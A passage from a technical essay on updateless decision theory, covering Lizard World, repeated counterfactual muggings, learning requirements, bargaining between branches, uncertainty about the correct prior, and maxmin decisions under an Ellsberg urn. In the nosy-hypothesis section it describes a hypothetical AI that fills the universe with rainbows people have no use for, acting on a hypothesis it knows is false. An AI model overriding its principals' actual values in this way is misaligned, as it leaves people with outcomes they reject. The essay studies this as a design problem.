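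Dai's example is as hard for an updateful agent as for an updateless one, because no observation could rule out a god who never intervenes. But an updateless agent also has to worry about odd hypotheses that its observations have ruled out, and a broad prior contains far more of these than of odd hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen.

In more ordinary settings, an updateful learner can recover from a vague prior. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness in Linear-Gaussian Bandits*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses an act and receives a noisy payoff, without knowing at first how payoffs depend on acts. In each round it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. They found that a more spread-out prior makes the learner do worse at the beginning but not in the long run. Their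 setting has no predictors, and their prior is vague about numbers, not full of strange beings. Still, an updateless agent with lizards in its prior has no such guarantee that its losses will end.

Another reader objected that for every world that rewards refusing Omega, there may be an opposite world that rewards paying. Demski replied that he had overstated his point. He doesn't expect everything to cancel, but now claims only that a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind will probably produce many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

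If the rewards are large, they would have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose Lizard World has a prior probability of 1%, a world where the lizards reward paying instead has 0.9%, and both offer $10 million. Refusing Omega has an expected value of $100,000. Paying has an expected value of about $94,856, with $90,000 from the opposite lizards and the rest from Omega's game. The agent therefore refuses because the probabilities of the two lizard worlds differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

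A third reader suggested that limits on computing power would stop the lizards from influencing an agent's decisions. Thinking about Lizard World takes effort that an agent could spend on more likely worlds. Lizards with resources like ours would have the same reason to ignore us, and lizards with vastly more would gain little by offering rewards to agents who can't work out what the lizards want. This gives an agent with limited computing power a practical reason not to think about the lizards, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has already thought of them and done the calculation.

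### One coin toss, repeated for ever

In Demski's other example, Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. You pay. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is using the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have worked out what you would do after tails and given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid.

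Under the prior, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, so each week's payment is worth $4,950, like the first. Demski assumes that money is equally valuable to you however much you have, and that you discount later weeks so that the total is finite. Discounting reduces the value of later payments but keeps it positive. A policy of paying in only some weeks is therefore worth more than always refusing and less than always paying, so the best policy is to pay every week forever.

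A fresh toss each week would have the same expected value, but your experience would be very different.

| After 100 weeks of paying | One toss for all weeks | A fresh toss each week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total before any toss | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| What happens | You gain $1,000,000 or lose $10,000, with equal probability | You win in about half the weeks |
| If the first toss lands tails | You have lost $10,000 and will never win | You can expect to win about half of the other weeks |

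Demski expects many people to pay cheerfully for the first few weeks, when heads still feels like a real possibility, and to feel foolish by the hundredth. (He thinks a digit of pi in place of the coin would make them more uneasy still.)

Several readers did not share Demski's unease. Dai was happy to keep paying. One reader said the repetition adds nothing, because Omega might as well have come once and asked for a regular payment. Another asked why Demski didn't raise the stakes of a single toss instead. You were already certain of tails when you first paid, so you learn nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth. Demski came to think that his example persuades mainly people who already agree with him, and that Lizard World makes the point better. But the repeated toss does isolate one feature of updatelessness, that you can be certain of a fact for any length of time without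 ever including it in the probabilities you use to judge your policy.

### Two requirements for learning

Demski proposes two ways to define learning from such facts. Let P₀ be an agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be the result of updating P₀ on the agent's first n observations.

**Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's choices maximize expected utility under Pₙ.

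**Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit as time passes.

Learning-UDT covers the case n = 0, so the agent must eventually do what is best under its original prior, P₀, as well as under P₁, P₂ and every later set of probabilities. This is possible only if the same acts eventually become best under all of them. In the repeated mugging on one toss, that never happens. Paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing every week is best under any Pₙ that includes the result of the toss, so no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT there. The requirement is more a restriction on the priors and problems for which UDT and learning are compatible than a rule for choosing acts.

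Any agent can follow Eventual Learning, whatever its prior, because updating late is enough. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week, and in week t it judges policies by what it knew in week t/10, rounded down. If it learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, it adds this to its prior in week 10.

| Agent | One toss for all weeks | A fresh toss each week |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful, with no way to bind itself | Never pays | Never pays |
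| Updateless under P₀ | Always pays | Always pays |
| Eventual Learning with this delay | Pays for nine weeks, then refuses | Always pays |

The third agent always pays for fresh tosses because each new result is too recent to count. It also eventually escapes from Lizard World. Once its prior includes enough evidence that it is on Earth, it stops counting the lizards' reward and begins to pay Omega. In effect, it is Wyeth's agent with a cutoff date for updating that moves steadily forward, so every fact eventually enters its prior.

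The definition doesn't fix the length of the delay. With f(t) = t there is no delay, and the agent is fully updateful. Demski wants a slower f, so that the agent learns to pay when Omega uses a fresh coin each time. But any delay is too short for some problems. A hitchhiker who updates on everything after exactly a year would pay a driver who wants the money on arrival. If the driver instead gives him two years to pay, he will have updated on having reached town by the time the bill is due and won't pay, so a driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert.

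Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that a UDT agent can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, and that anyone who applies UDT to a problem has implicitly assumed that the agent could learn about the problem. He does not fully endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and he leaves open whether an agent with a suitably rich prior could follow classic UDT and still satisfy it.

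### Ignoring a good reason

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a dialogue with an imagined critic who defends classic UDT. The critic argues that an updateless agent gives up value in its own branch only when it expects to gain more in other branches. In the critic's view, this is a good reason to give up the value, and an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning must eventually ignore it.

The critic adds that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent and would want to rewrite itself. Before the toss, an agent with the delay in the table expects to pay for nine weeks after tails, which is worth $44,550 without discounting. A policy of paying for a hundred weeks is worth $495,000, so the agent would pay up to $450,450 to bind itself to that policy.

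Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so the critic could not assume that an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself either. The theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched a year later weaken this reply, but only for agents that meet their assumptions. His other reply, which does not depend on such theorems, is about whether the agent can trust its prior. The best policy is never worse than updating, and is sometimes better, when judged by a prior you trust. Philosophers assume that the prior describes the situation correctly when they set up a decision problem. An agent that starts with a broad prior cannot assume this, and a reason that is good according to its prior may not be a good reason. The critic can answer that an agent has no beliefs to trust except its own. Demski responds that people are still finding out which prior they should endorse,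 which takes the argument beyond the problem of broad priors.

### Limiting what other branches can demand

One could restrict the prior instead of changing the decision theory. Demski suggests assuming that *cross-branch dependence*, the extent to which acts in one branch affect another, is bounded. The agent may still believe in predictors that reward it for its behavior in other branches, but its concern for any one branch cannot influence its choices forever.

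Suppose the agent will face a long series of muggings on Earth, each with a fresh coin, and its prior gives Earth and Lizard World equal probability. The lizards have $1 million in all and pay a separate bonus for each mugging that the agent would refuse. The agent refuses a mugging only if its bonus is more than $4,950. The lizards can afford at most 202 such bonuses, so the agent refuses at most 202 times and otherwise pays, which means the lizards hardly matter over a long enough life. If they instead pay the whole million only to agents who never pay Omega, the agent compares that sum with everything it could gain from the muggings, and a large enough prize can make it refuse them all. An assumption of bounded dependence rules out lizards who attach an ever larger total reward to an endless series of choices.

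Diffractor tries to make this idea precise in *UDT1.01*. He measures the influence of one situation on another by how much acting differently in the first would change the probability of what the agent observes in the second. If the influences add up, they can't be large everywhere, because no probability can go below 0 or above 1. An early moment can then control only a limited number of later choices. As a rough guide, the agent should choose according to its own situation when the prior probability of being in that situation is greater than that situation's influence on the early moment. Diffractor warns that an agent in a very improbable sequence of events might go on deferring to its earliest self indefinitely. Paying Omega in a situation with a prior probability of one in a million adds less than a cent to the value of a policy, so even a tiny bonus can outweigh it.

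In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor's algorithm separates an act's effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches. It also corrects for mistakes that the earlier self expects the later self to make. Everything except the ordinary effects on the future must fit within a limited budget.

Theorists who study learning already make a similar assumption about *traps*, mistakes that an agent can't undo. If one of several unmarked buttons might kill you, it can be rational never to press any of them, and then you never find out what the others do. No theory can guarantee that an agent will learn the best behavior where there are traps, so theorists often assume there are none, though they don't believe this about the real world. Demski regards bounded dependence in the same way, as an assumption that lets one study how an updateless agent would learn. Vanessa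 Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, draws the same comparison in a comment under Demski's essay. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, which keeps it from discovering every opportunity.

The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that unless reality limits such dependence too, making the assumption amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality does not rule out Lizard World or an endless mugging on one toss. However, he suspects that a limit might follow from the fact that minds are limited. Dependence between branches exists for an agent only if it believes that somebody's prediction matches what it would do, and a finite agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. That would limit the number of beings it has to consider at any moment, but a single belief about lizards who watch everything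 it does could still govern all its choices.

### Bargaining between branches

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor separately suggested to Demski that the branches might bargain with each other instead of adding up their gains. One well-known method, Nash bargaining, chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains relative to no agreement.

Demski applies this to a series of five requests on a single coin toss. You start with $500. After tails, Omega asks you for $100 five times. After heads, you receive $10,000 for each payment you would have made after tails. If you would pay k times, the product of your final wealth after tails and after heads is (500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k).

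| Payments | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent using classic UDT maximizes the average, so it pays all five times. An agent following the bargain pays only twice, because each successive payment takes a larger share of what is left in the tails branch. This matches the intuition that you should pay Omega sometimes but not forever.

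The result depends on what you would have in each branch without an agreement. Demski sets this at $0. But if you refuse every request, you keep your $500 in both branches. Compared with that, you can only lose by paying in the tails branch, so you would never agree to it. Demski concedes this when he says that you have nothing to offer in return from the heads branch, and he imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain. If Omega also ran a second game on the same toss, in which you paid after heads and gained after tails, paying in both games would leave you $9,900 ahead in each branch, and you would have a reason to agree in both.

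An agent could also settle on two payments without any bargaining. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so an ordinary updateless agent that gave the coin even odds and valued its wealth logarithmically would also stop at two payments. The example may therefore show only that money matters more to you when you have little of it.

Bargaining has a clearer advantage against the lizards. Demski hopes that it would justify mostly ignoring worlds that make "greedy" claims on the agent's choices. He compares them to utility monsters, imaginary beings who enjoy everything so much more than anyone else that a utilitarian would give them all there is. Suppose the agent pays Omega in a share x of many muggings on Earth, each with its own coin, and the lizards' reward is proportional to the share it refuses. A common variant of Nash bargaining gives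 each party influence in proportion to a weight, for which we can use its prior probability. With a probability p for Lizard World, the agent then maximizes

x^(1 − p) × (1 − x)^p

which is highest when x = 1 − p. If Lizard World has a probability of 1%, the agent refuses 1% of the muggings, whether the lizards offer $6,000 or $6 billion. Multiplying the reward by a million multiplies every value of the product by the same amount and leaves the best share where it was. The agent still makes a small sacrifice for ever to a world it knows it is not in, but the lizards can no longer buy a larger one.

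Demski returned to the idea in *Coherent Care*, a later essay that mostly defends UDT. He considers the need for a prior a real drawback of the theory, since causal and evidential decision theory can recommend an act from the agent's present beliefs alone. The essay also describes a version called Geometric UDT, which groups possible worlds by what the agent might turn out to care about. The agent may not choose a policy if another would be better for one group and no worse for any. If all worlds are in one group, this is classic UDT, and the agent pays Omega. If heads and tails are in different groups, paying is better for one group but worse for the other, so the rule allows the agent to pay or refuse. An agent that cares only about the world it is actually in may then refuse without being in conflict with itself. Demski says he has not fully worked out the details.

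## Uncertainty about which prior is right

An agent could ignore imaginary lizards if its prior gave them almost no weight. But someone would have to know which prior to give it, and people don't even know which prior they should have themselves. Demski argues in the dialogue from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that this uncertainty is a reason to update.

### Demski's argument

Demski asks his imagined critic to suppose that we have discovered exactly what humans value and can build a working UDT agent to pursue it. We only have to choose its prior. The critic would use exactly our own. With a broader prior, the agent would make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in. With a better-informed one, it might refuse trades between branches that we would happily make. But nobody can write down the human prior, so the critic suggests that the AI should study people and estimate it. Demski then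 asks whether the AI should be updateless about what it finds. The argument that follows has six steps:

1. We have narrowed our prior down to two candidates, P1 and P2, and can't tell which is ours. In fact it is P1.
2. A more capable reasoner, such as the AI, could find out.
3. If the AI acts on an even mixture of P1 and P2, the result will be a catastrophe by the lights of P1.
4. So the AI should update on which prior is ours and judge its policies by that prior alone.
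5. We stand in the same position towards ourselves, because we are still working out which prior is right.
6. So we should also update on which prior is right.

Suppose P1 gives a 40% probability that the box holds No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega, and P2 gives 10%. The threshold for refusing is still about 33%, so refusing is better under P1 and paying is better under P2. An even mixture of the two priors gives 25%, so an AI that acts on the mixture pays. Under P1, paying has an expected value of $2,970 and refusing has an expected value of $4,000, so the AI loses $1,030 in expectation by paying. With higher stakes, the same mistake could be catastrophic.

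The critic accepts the fourth step, and Demski replies that the critic has just invented his new decision theory. The first four steps concern whether humans would have reason to wish that an AI's design were different, and in this case they would. Demski and colleagues later included this kind of question in the study of tiling.

The fifth step is harder to accept. We can call the AI's choice a catastrophe because, in the story, P1 is our prior. Someone torn between P1 and P2 doesn't know which prior is his. He knows that acting on the mixture will turn out badly if P1 is right, but that acting on P1 will turn out badly if P2 is right. Since he gives the two even odds, the mixture is a sensible compromise unless he can do something better than compromise.

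### Making the act depend on the answer

Vladimir Slepnev objected in the comments that an ordinary updateless agent can already do something better. He imagines two envelopes, one that contains $100 and one that costs you $10,000 to open. A long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent's prior can include the fact that the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation picks out. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens the envelope with the $100. Otherwise it opens neither, because opening one at random has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. Slepnev couldn't see where the agent needed to update.

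The same reply works for P1 and P2. The AI can adopt a policy that refers to what it will find out:

| Policy | Value if P1 is right | Value if P2 is right | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Omega | $2,970 | $4,455 | $3,712.50 |
| Always refuse | $4,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Refuse if P1 is right, pay if P2 is | $4,000 | $4,455 | $4,227.50 |

The third policy is best under the mixture, so an updateless AI adopts it and takes whichever action is best under the right prior. If Slepnev is right, the third step of Demski's argument describes an AI that has not considered all its policies. The mixture is dangerous only if the AI does the same thing whatever it discovers.

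The table applies only if Omega and No-mega judge the AI by what it would do given the answer it actually found. So Slepnev's reply depends on the same condition that makes updating agree with the best policy in ordinary problems.

### Hypotheses that care about other worlds

Demski answers with an example about values instead of priors. An AI thinks it equally likely that rainbows or puppies are what ultimately matters, and it will find out which before it acts. In rainbow world, where rainbows matter, puppies are worth nothing and filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. In puppy world, rainbows are worth nothing and filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

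An updateless AI handles this well. If it makes rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows scores 50, and always making puppies scores 45. The best policy is to find out what matters and then make it, as Slepnev would expect.

Demski then changes the example so that if rainbows are what matters, they count as much in puppy world as in rainbow world, and the same goes for puppies. He calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors". An AI that always makes rainbows now has a 50% chance of scoring 100 twice, once for each world.

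| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever thing matters | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever thing doesn't matter | 0 | 95 |

The best policy is now to make rainbows everywhere. Even if the AI learns for certain that puppies are what matters, it will still fill the universe with rainbows, because its policy weighs the two hypotheses by their prior probabilities.

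This can happen even if the hypotheses don't value both worlds equally. Let w be the weight that the rainbow hypothesis gives to rainbows in puppy world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 100 × (1 + w), which is more than 95 if w is above 0.9. The hypothesis has to be this nosy only because puppies are worth nearly as much as rainbows in this example. If they were worth only 10, any w above 0.1 would be enough. In general, w has to be greater than the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows. This comparison is the same whether or not the puppy hypothesis is nosy too, so a single nosy hypothesis with high stakes can stop the AI from acting on what it learns.

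Slepnev doubted that nosy hypotheses make sense. In his example, such a hypothesis would seem to imply that the left envelope contains the $100 even in the world where the right envelope contains it, which is a contradiction. The example has no sensible nosy version because the location of the money is a fact about one world. But a person's values can apply to other worlds too. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong usually thinks it would be wrong even in a world where he had grown up to enjoy it.

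That ordinary judgement is not enough for Demski's argument, because someone can condemn cruelty in a merely possible world without treating it as a loss he should make sacrifices to prevent. Under a nosy hypothesis, the value of this world has to depend partly on what would have happened in the other one. Demski shows that a utility function can have this property without contradiction if it assigns value to mathematical facts, such as the number of rainbows in the output of certain computations. The AI has no influence over most computations, so these values usually don't affect what it does. But some computations are good models of puppy world, including the AI, and what the AI would do there affects how many rainbows they contain. Since mathematical facts are the same in every world, rainbows the AI would have made in puppy world can add to the value of rainbow world under the rainbow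 hypothesis.

So nosy hypotheses are coherent, but not necessarily plausible. Demski's argument doesn't require them to be plausible, since a broad prior will contain implausible hypotheses too, and he thinks an agent can hardly exclude them all without learning. His example of a nosy hypothesis for probabilities is Lizard World.

He also grants that his opponent could find nosy hypotheses reasonable. To that opponent, making rainbows in puppy world is just another counterfactual mugging, in which the AI gives up 90 in one branch for 100 in the other. The objection then has to be that if people in fact value puppies, the AI will leave them with a universe of rainbows they have no use for, because of a hypothesis about their values that it knows is false. They would have reason to wish they had built it to update.

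### Trusting beliefs that you can't yet write down

Demski's critic also defends sticking with one prior by arguing that an agent's prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give, so any replacement will look worse to it. The critic cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who showed that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how well it expects them to guide its later decisions will tend to rate its own highest. Suppose an agent gives No-mega a probability of 25% and someone offers to change this to 40%. The change would make the agent refuse Omega. By its present beliefs, refusing is worth $2,500 and paying is worth $3,712.50, so it turns the offer down.

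Demski replies that this holds only for beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more of the evidence, even though she doesn't know what he believes. She can trust her own future beliefs for the same reason. Philosophers call this kind of trust the *reflection principle*. Bas van Fraassen applied it to a person's future self in 1984, and Skyrms relied on a form of it when he extended Good's theorem. Demski writes it as

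P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

If Alice supposes that Bob gives X a probability of y, she gives X a probability of y too. Suppose she thinks Bob's probability for No-mega is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Her own probability is the average, 25%. If she asks Bob, she will adopt his probability, refusing Omega if it is 40% and paying if it is 10%. Before she asks, this policy is worth $4,227.50 to her. That is $515 more than always paying, so she should be willing to spend up to $515 to find out what Bob thinks. She would pay nothing to switch to 40% without hearing from him.

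The critic accepts this but doesn't think Alice's prior changes. Her original prior already includes the instruction to follow Bob, so when she hears his number, she only looks up what to do. Like Slepnev's objection, this treats doubt about the prior as an ordinary observation.

Demski answers that Alice's prior may be too small to hold the instruction. To plan for everything Bob might believe, she has to represent all his possible beliefs inside her own. If Bob has opinions on just 20 questions and holds each with one of ten levels of confidence, there are 10²⁰ sets of opinions he might hold. Alice's policy needs an entry for each set unless she can treat the questions separately. If Bob's mind is at least as large as hers, she can't fit every version of it inside her own. The problem is especially serious when Bob is Alice's future self, because she expects to learn things and think of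 arguments that she can't yet describe.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a similar difficulty for an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The successor will have to act in situations the first agent can't understand, and respect the first agent's goals despite seeing that they are inconsistent. The first agent has to trust the successor's way of reasoning, because it can't list what the successor might conclude and choose a response to each conclusion in advance.

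The critic can interpret the size problem as a result of limited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power would plan for every set of beliefs it might come to hold, and an agent with less power updates because that takes less computation. On this interpretation, updating is a shortcut and UDT remains the ideal. Demski allows that this is one way to think about it, but he worries that it leaves the ideal unquestioned. In the argument about P1 and P2, he tries to show that even someone with a working UDT agent could have a reason to update, since they would still have to decide which prior to give it.

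The reflection principle also fails when an agent is unsure which beliefs are right. Dorst's *Evidence* gives an example in which you and Imani have the same evidence, but only one of you, the expert, has responded to it correctly. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever it is, is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Under the reflection principle, you should be 50% confident too. But Imani is 100% confident, so the expert must be you, and your confidence that it is Imani should drop to zero.

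An agent can learn which prior is right and then lose that information by adopting the prior. Suppose P1 assigns probability 1 to P1 being the right prior, while P2 assigns one half to each. If an agent discovers that P2 is right and adopts P2 as it stands, it goes back to giving P1 a probability of one half. Dorst explains that when you know something an expert didn't, you should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning it, not the opinion the expert had. So the agent should adopt P2 conditioned on P2 being right. The instruction "update on which prior is right" is therefore incomplete, since it doesn't specify how much else the agent should keep of what it has learned.

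Dorst replaces the reflection principle with a weaker one, which he calls Trust. In its simplest form, Trust requires that if you learn the expert is *at least* 70% confident of something, you should be at least 70% confident of it too. This causes no problem in Imani's case. If you learn that the expert is at least 50% confident that Imani is the expert, you have learned nothing, since that is true of both of you, and you stay at 50%. Dorst proves that Trust is necessary and sufficient for an agent to always prefer to use free evidence. An agent can therefore doubt its own prior and still have the usual reason to keep learning, though the theorem is about evidence and doesn't cover predictors who react to what the agent would do.

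Economists have also modeled agents that replace one prior with another. Schipper (2025) describes an agent that holds several priors and acts only on the one it is most confident in. When it becomes aware of a new event, it revises all the priors and its confidence in them, and may then act on a different one. Such an agent can dismiss its old prior, which conditionalizing never does. But a small change in confidence can also change its behavior abruptly. It refuses to pay Omega if it has 51% confidence in P1, but pays if that falls to 49%. The prior it switches to is also a revised version of one it already had, so the model doesn't cover how an agent could recognize a better prior that it didn't start with.

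### What could make a prior correct

The argument about P1 and P2 begins as a search for *our* prior and ends as a search for the *right* prior, which may be different.

"Our prior" could mean the probabilities people actually start from, as far as they have any. The AI could then look for it empirically, by studying how people bet, what surprises them and what they take for granted, and working out which prior best explains all this. But people might not want to keep the prior it found. If the AI found that you give No-mega a probability of 40% only because a film frightened you when you were six, you would probably not want it to use that number to make decisions for you.

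Demski makes this change himself near the end of the dialogue. The critic thinks the AI should update because we don't know our own beliefs. Demski thinks this is subtly wrong and prefers to say that we are unsure which beliefs we endorse as a standard. On this view, the correct prior is the one you would settle on after thinking carefully about how to assign probabilities.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest a similar standard in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They point out that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary, or may come from principles that the agent would reject on reflection. They think it plausible that the agent should then be able to revisit its commitments, judging its policies by the prior that, on its present views, it *should have* assigned at the start. They apply this mainly to possibilities the agent had not thought of. They leave open what "should have" means, but are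 attracted to the idea that an agent has principles for assigning priors and can change those principles as it reflects.

The principle you use to choose a prior can determine what you do. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that you have no reason to distinguish. If you apply it to Omega and No-mega, each gets 50%, so refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475. A preference for simple hypotheses might give No-mega a much lower probability, because any description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer. Paying could then be the better policy. You could spend a long time deciding between these principles without observing anything new.

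Reflection may also lead to more than one answer. Two people who start with the same beliefs could read the same arguments in different orders and end up endorsing different priors. If so, "the prior you would endorse on reflection" doesn't identify a particular prior until you specify how the reflection goes.

A third possibility is that some probabilities are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. The description of the counterfactual mugging seems to assume this when it calls the coin fair. A strict subjectivist denies that any coin is really fair. It lands one way or the other, and the even odds only express somebody's ignorance. But if that is all they express, it is hard to see what mistake you would make by using a different prior in Omega's game. Demski argues that anyone who asks which prior to use with UDT already needs a standard for priors other than accuracy. (A prior that gave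 tails a probability of 1 would have been perfectly accurate about Nesov's coin, and it would have told you not to pay.)

Demski compares his own view to a form of moral realism and calls it "subjectively objective". The standard for priors comes from how we reason, but we can still be wrong about what it requires. For coins, he suggests a standard close to frequency: a toss is fair if he can naturally see it as one of a series in which heads comes up about half the time and he, with his limited intelligence, can find no pattern to exploit. This is also why he thinks a predictor's long record matters. This frequency standard gives much less guidance about No-mega, because nobody has opened a long series of boxes, and none about a hypothesis that describes the whole universe.

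He also suspects that some people who call the prior subjective don't treat it that way. They adopt the Solomonoff prior as a description of their own uncertainty and end up believing in a multiverse where every computation exists. They then treat the probability of an event as something like the share of real worlds in which it happens. If you believe in such a multiverse, you think paying Omega makes somebody in another world richer, which is a much better reason to pay than the one Nesov intended. But that reason should persuade only people who think the multiverse exists.

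Wei Dai thinks choosing a prior is a task for philosophy, not for learning. He is not sure that the prior is subjective, and he considers that question part of the same task. Demski agreed that the problems he raises are close to philosophical ones and that it would be good to state them in those terms.

If Dai is right, UDT can stay as it is. Philosophers would work out which prior is correct, and the agent would adopt it and from then on use its observations only to select acts. Revising a prior because of a philosophical argument corrects the theory's input, which is different from updating on what happened in the world. But agents have to act before the philosophy is finished. Someone who pays Omega today uses the prior he has today, and if he expects to revise that prior, he has to decide whether today's policy should bind him afterward.

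Slepnev's objection is also weakest here. His agent starts with a probability for each answer and uses these to find the best policy for acting on whichever answer turns up. The AI in Demski's example gives P1 and P2 even odds, and a critic can ask where those odds came from and whether they are correct. If the AI has a further prior over possible odds, the same question applies to that prior. At some point the AI has to use probabilities that it hasn't justified by any others. As a defender of UDT can point out, this is also true of an agent that updates. But an agent that updates on which prior is right can later drop the probabilities it started with, while an updateless agent will always use them to judge its policies.

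### Updates that somebody might punish

Martín Soto, whom Demski thanks for conversations behind the essay, doubts that an agent can make an exception for facts about its own prior. He argues that which prior is right, or which beliefs the agent endorses, is one more fact about the world, and someone could respond to how the agent's actions depend on it. Soto concludes that an agent has no fully general way to tell in advance which updates are safe.

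P1 and P2 can illustrate his objection. So far, No-mega has judged the AI by what it would do given the answer the AI actually found. Suppose instead that No-mega considers both answers the AI might have found, regardless of which one it did find, and pays $5,000 for each answer after which the AI would refuse Omega. If the AI refuses when P1 is right and pays when P2 is right, No-mega gives it $5,000 in either case.

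| Policy | No-mega takes the answer into account | No-mega ignores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if P1 is right, pay if P2 is | $4,227.50 | $3,477.50 |
| Always pay | $3,712.50 | $3,712.50 |
| Always refuse | $2,500 | $2,500 |

An AI that updates on which prior is right follows the first policy whichever kind of No-mega it faces. Compared with always paying, it gains $515 if No-mega takes the answer into account and loses $235 if No-mega doesn't. The assumption of fairness in the tiling theorems can't exclude the second kind, because that No-mega responds only to the AI's policy, however the AI arrived at it. If the AI isn't sure which kind it faces, updating has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of the second kind is below about 69%. But that probability is also part of a prior, which may be wrong.

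Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of update, at least while he looks for clean theoretical results. His condition is that the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption is false. Soto thinks this defeats the purpose of being updateless, because an agent that changes its prior after noticing that it is in a bad world loses whatever it could have gained by committing not to.

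Demski and Soto also disagree about whether a compromise is possible. Demski would have an agent pay a repeated mugger only some of the time. Soto answers that this only divides the decisions between updating and not updating. In each decision the agent either uses the information or doesn't, and it loses something either way. Demski sees no conflict between the two claims and adds that an agent can also randomize within a single decision. Soto describes the trade-off correctly, but it counts against refusing to update as much as against updating. An agent that sticks with the mixture to be safe from one kind of No-mega gives up $515 when it meets the other.

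Soto would therefore spend less effort on general theories and more on the case of humans in our physical world. Researchers could study which ways of getting information from people are robust, which kinds of act or reasoning are likely to uncover traps, and whether anything about our environment suggests that some updates are safer than others. Demski defends the general theory by comparing it to Newtonian gravity, which rests on assumptions physicists later gave up but in practice makes mostly the same predictions as the theory that replaced it. The comparison would be stronger with evidence of how often real agents meet anyone who punishes them for correcting their priors, but neither Demski nor Soto offers any.

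## Deciding with a set of priors

The AI that was torn between P1 and P2 gave the two priors even odds. An agent that sees no basis for those odds, or doubts that either prior is the correct one, can keep both and compare its options without averaging. The best-known way to do this is *maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989. The agent works out the expected utility of an option f under every prior p in its set C, and judges the option by the lowest result:

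V(f) = min over p in C of E(u(f)) under p

It then picks the option with the highest V. In the earlier example, always paying Omega was worth $2,970 under P1 and $4,455 under P2, and always refusing was worth $4,000 and $1,000. A maxmin agent compares $2,970 with $1,000 and pays.

For an agent with one prior, the best plan and the best later choice differ only if the agent's action in one branch affects its payoff in another. For a maxmin agent, they can differ even when nobody predicts its actions.

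### A reversal without a predictor

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Suppose you value money in proportion to its amount and a winning bet pays $90, so each winning ball adds $1 to the bet's expected value.

| Bet | Winning balls | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|
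| Red | 30 | $30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $30 |

A maxmin agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, and prefers betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. No single prior produces both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that experiments have confirmed Ellsberg's observation that people tend to prefer bets with known odds.

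Now suppose you win $90 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, an assistant tells you so, and you choose to bet on red or black. Planning to choose black amounts to betting on black-or-yellow, which is worth at least $60. Planning to choose red is worth at least $30, so you plan to choose black. The assistant draws a ball and says it is not yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + k), between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is k/(30 + k), between 0 and 2/3. Red is worth at least $30 and black may be worth nothing, so you choose red, a change of plan you could have foreseen before the draw.

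Your choice affects neither the payoff for yellow nor the probability of any color, so with a single prior you could maximize the plan's value one branch at a time. With a set of priors, this can fail if you judge plans by their worst case, because the minimum of a sum can be greater than the sum of the minimums. The plan to choose black is worth k dollars from the black balls and 60 − k dollars from the yellow ones. The total is $60 for every k, though either part can be zero. An urn with no black balls is the worst case for a bet on black, but it is also the urn in which you are most likely to win on yellow. After you learn that the ball isn't yellow, you still worry about that urn, but you no longer count the possible winnings on yellow.

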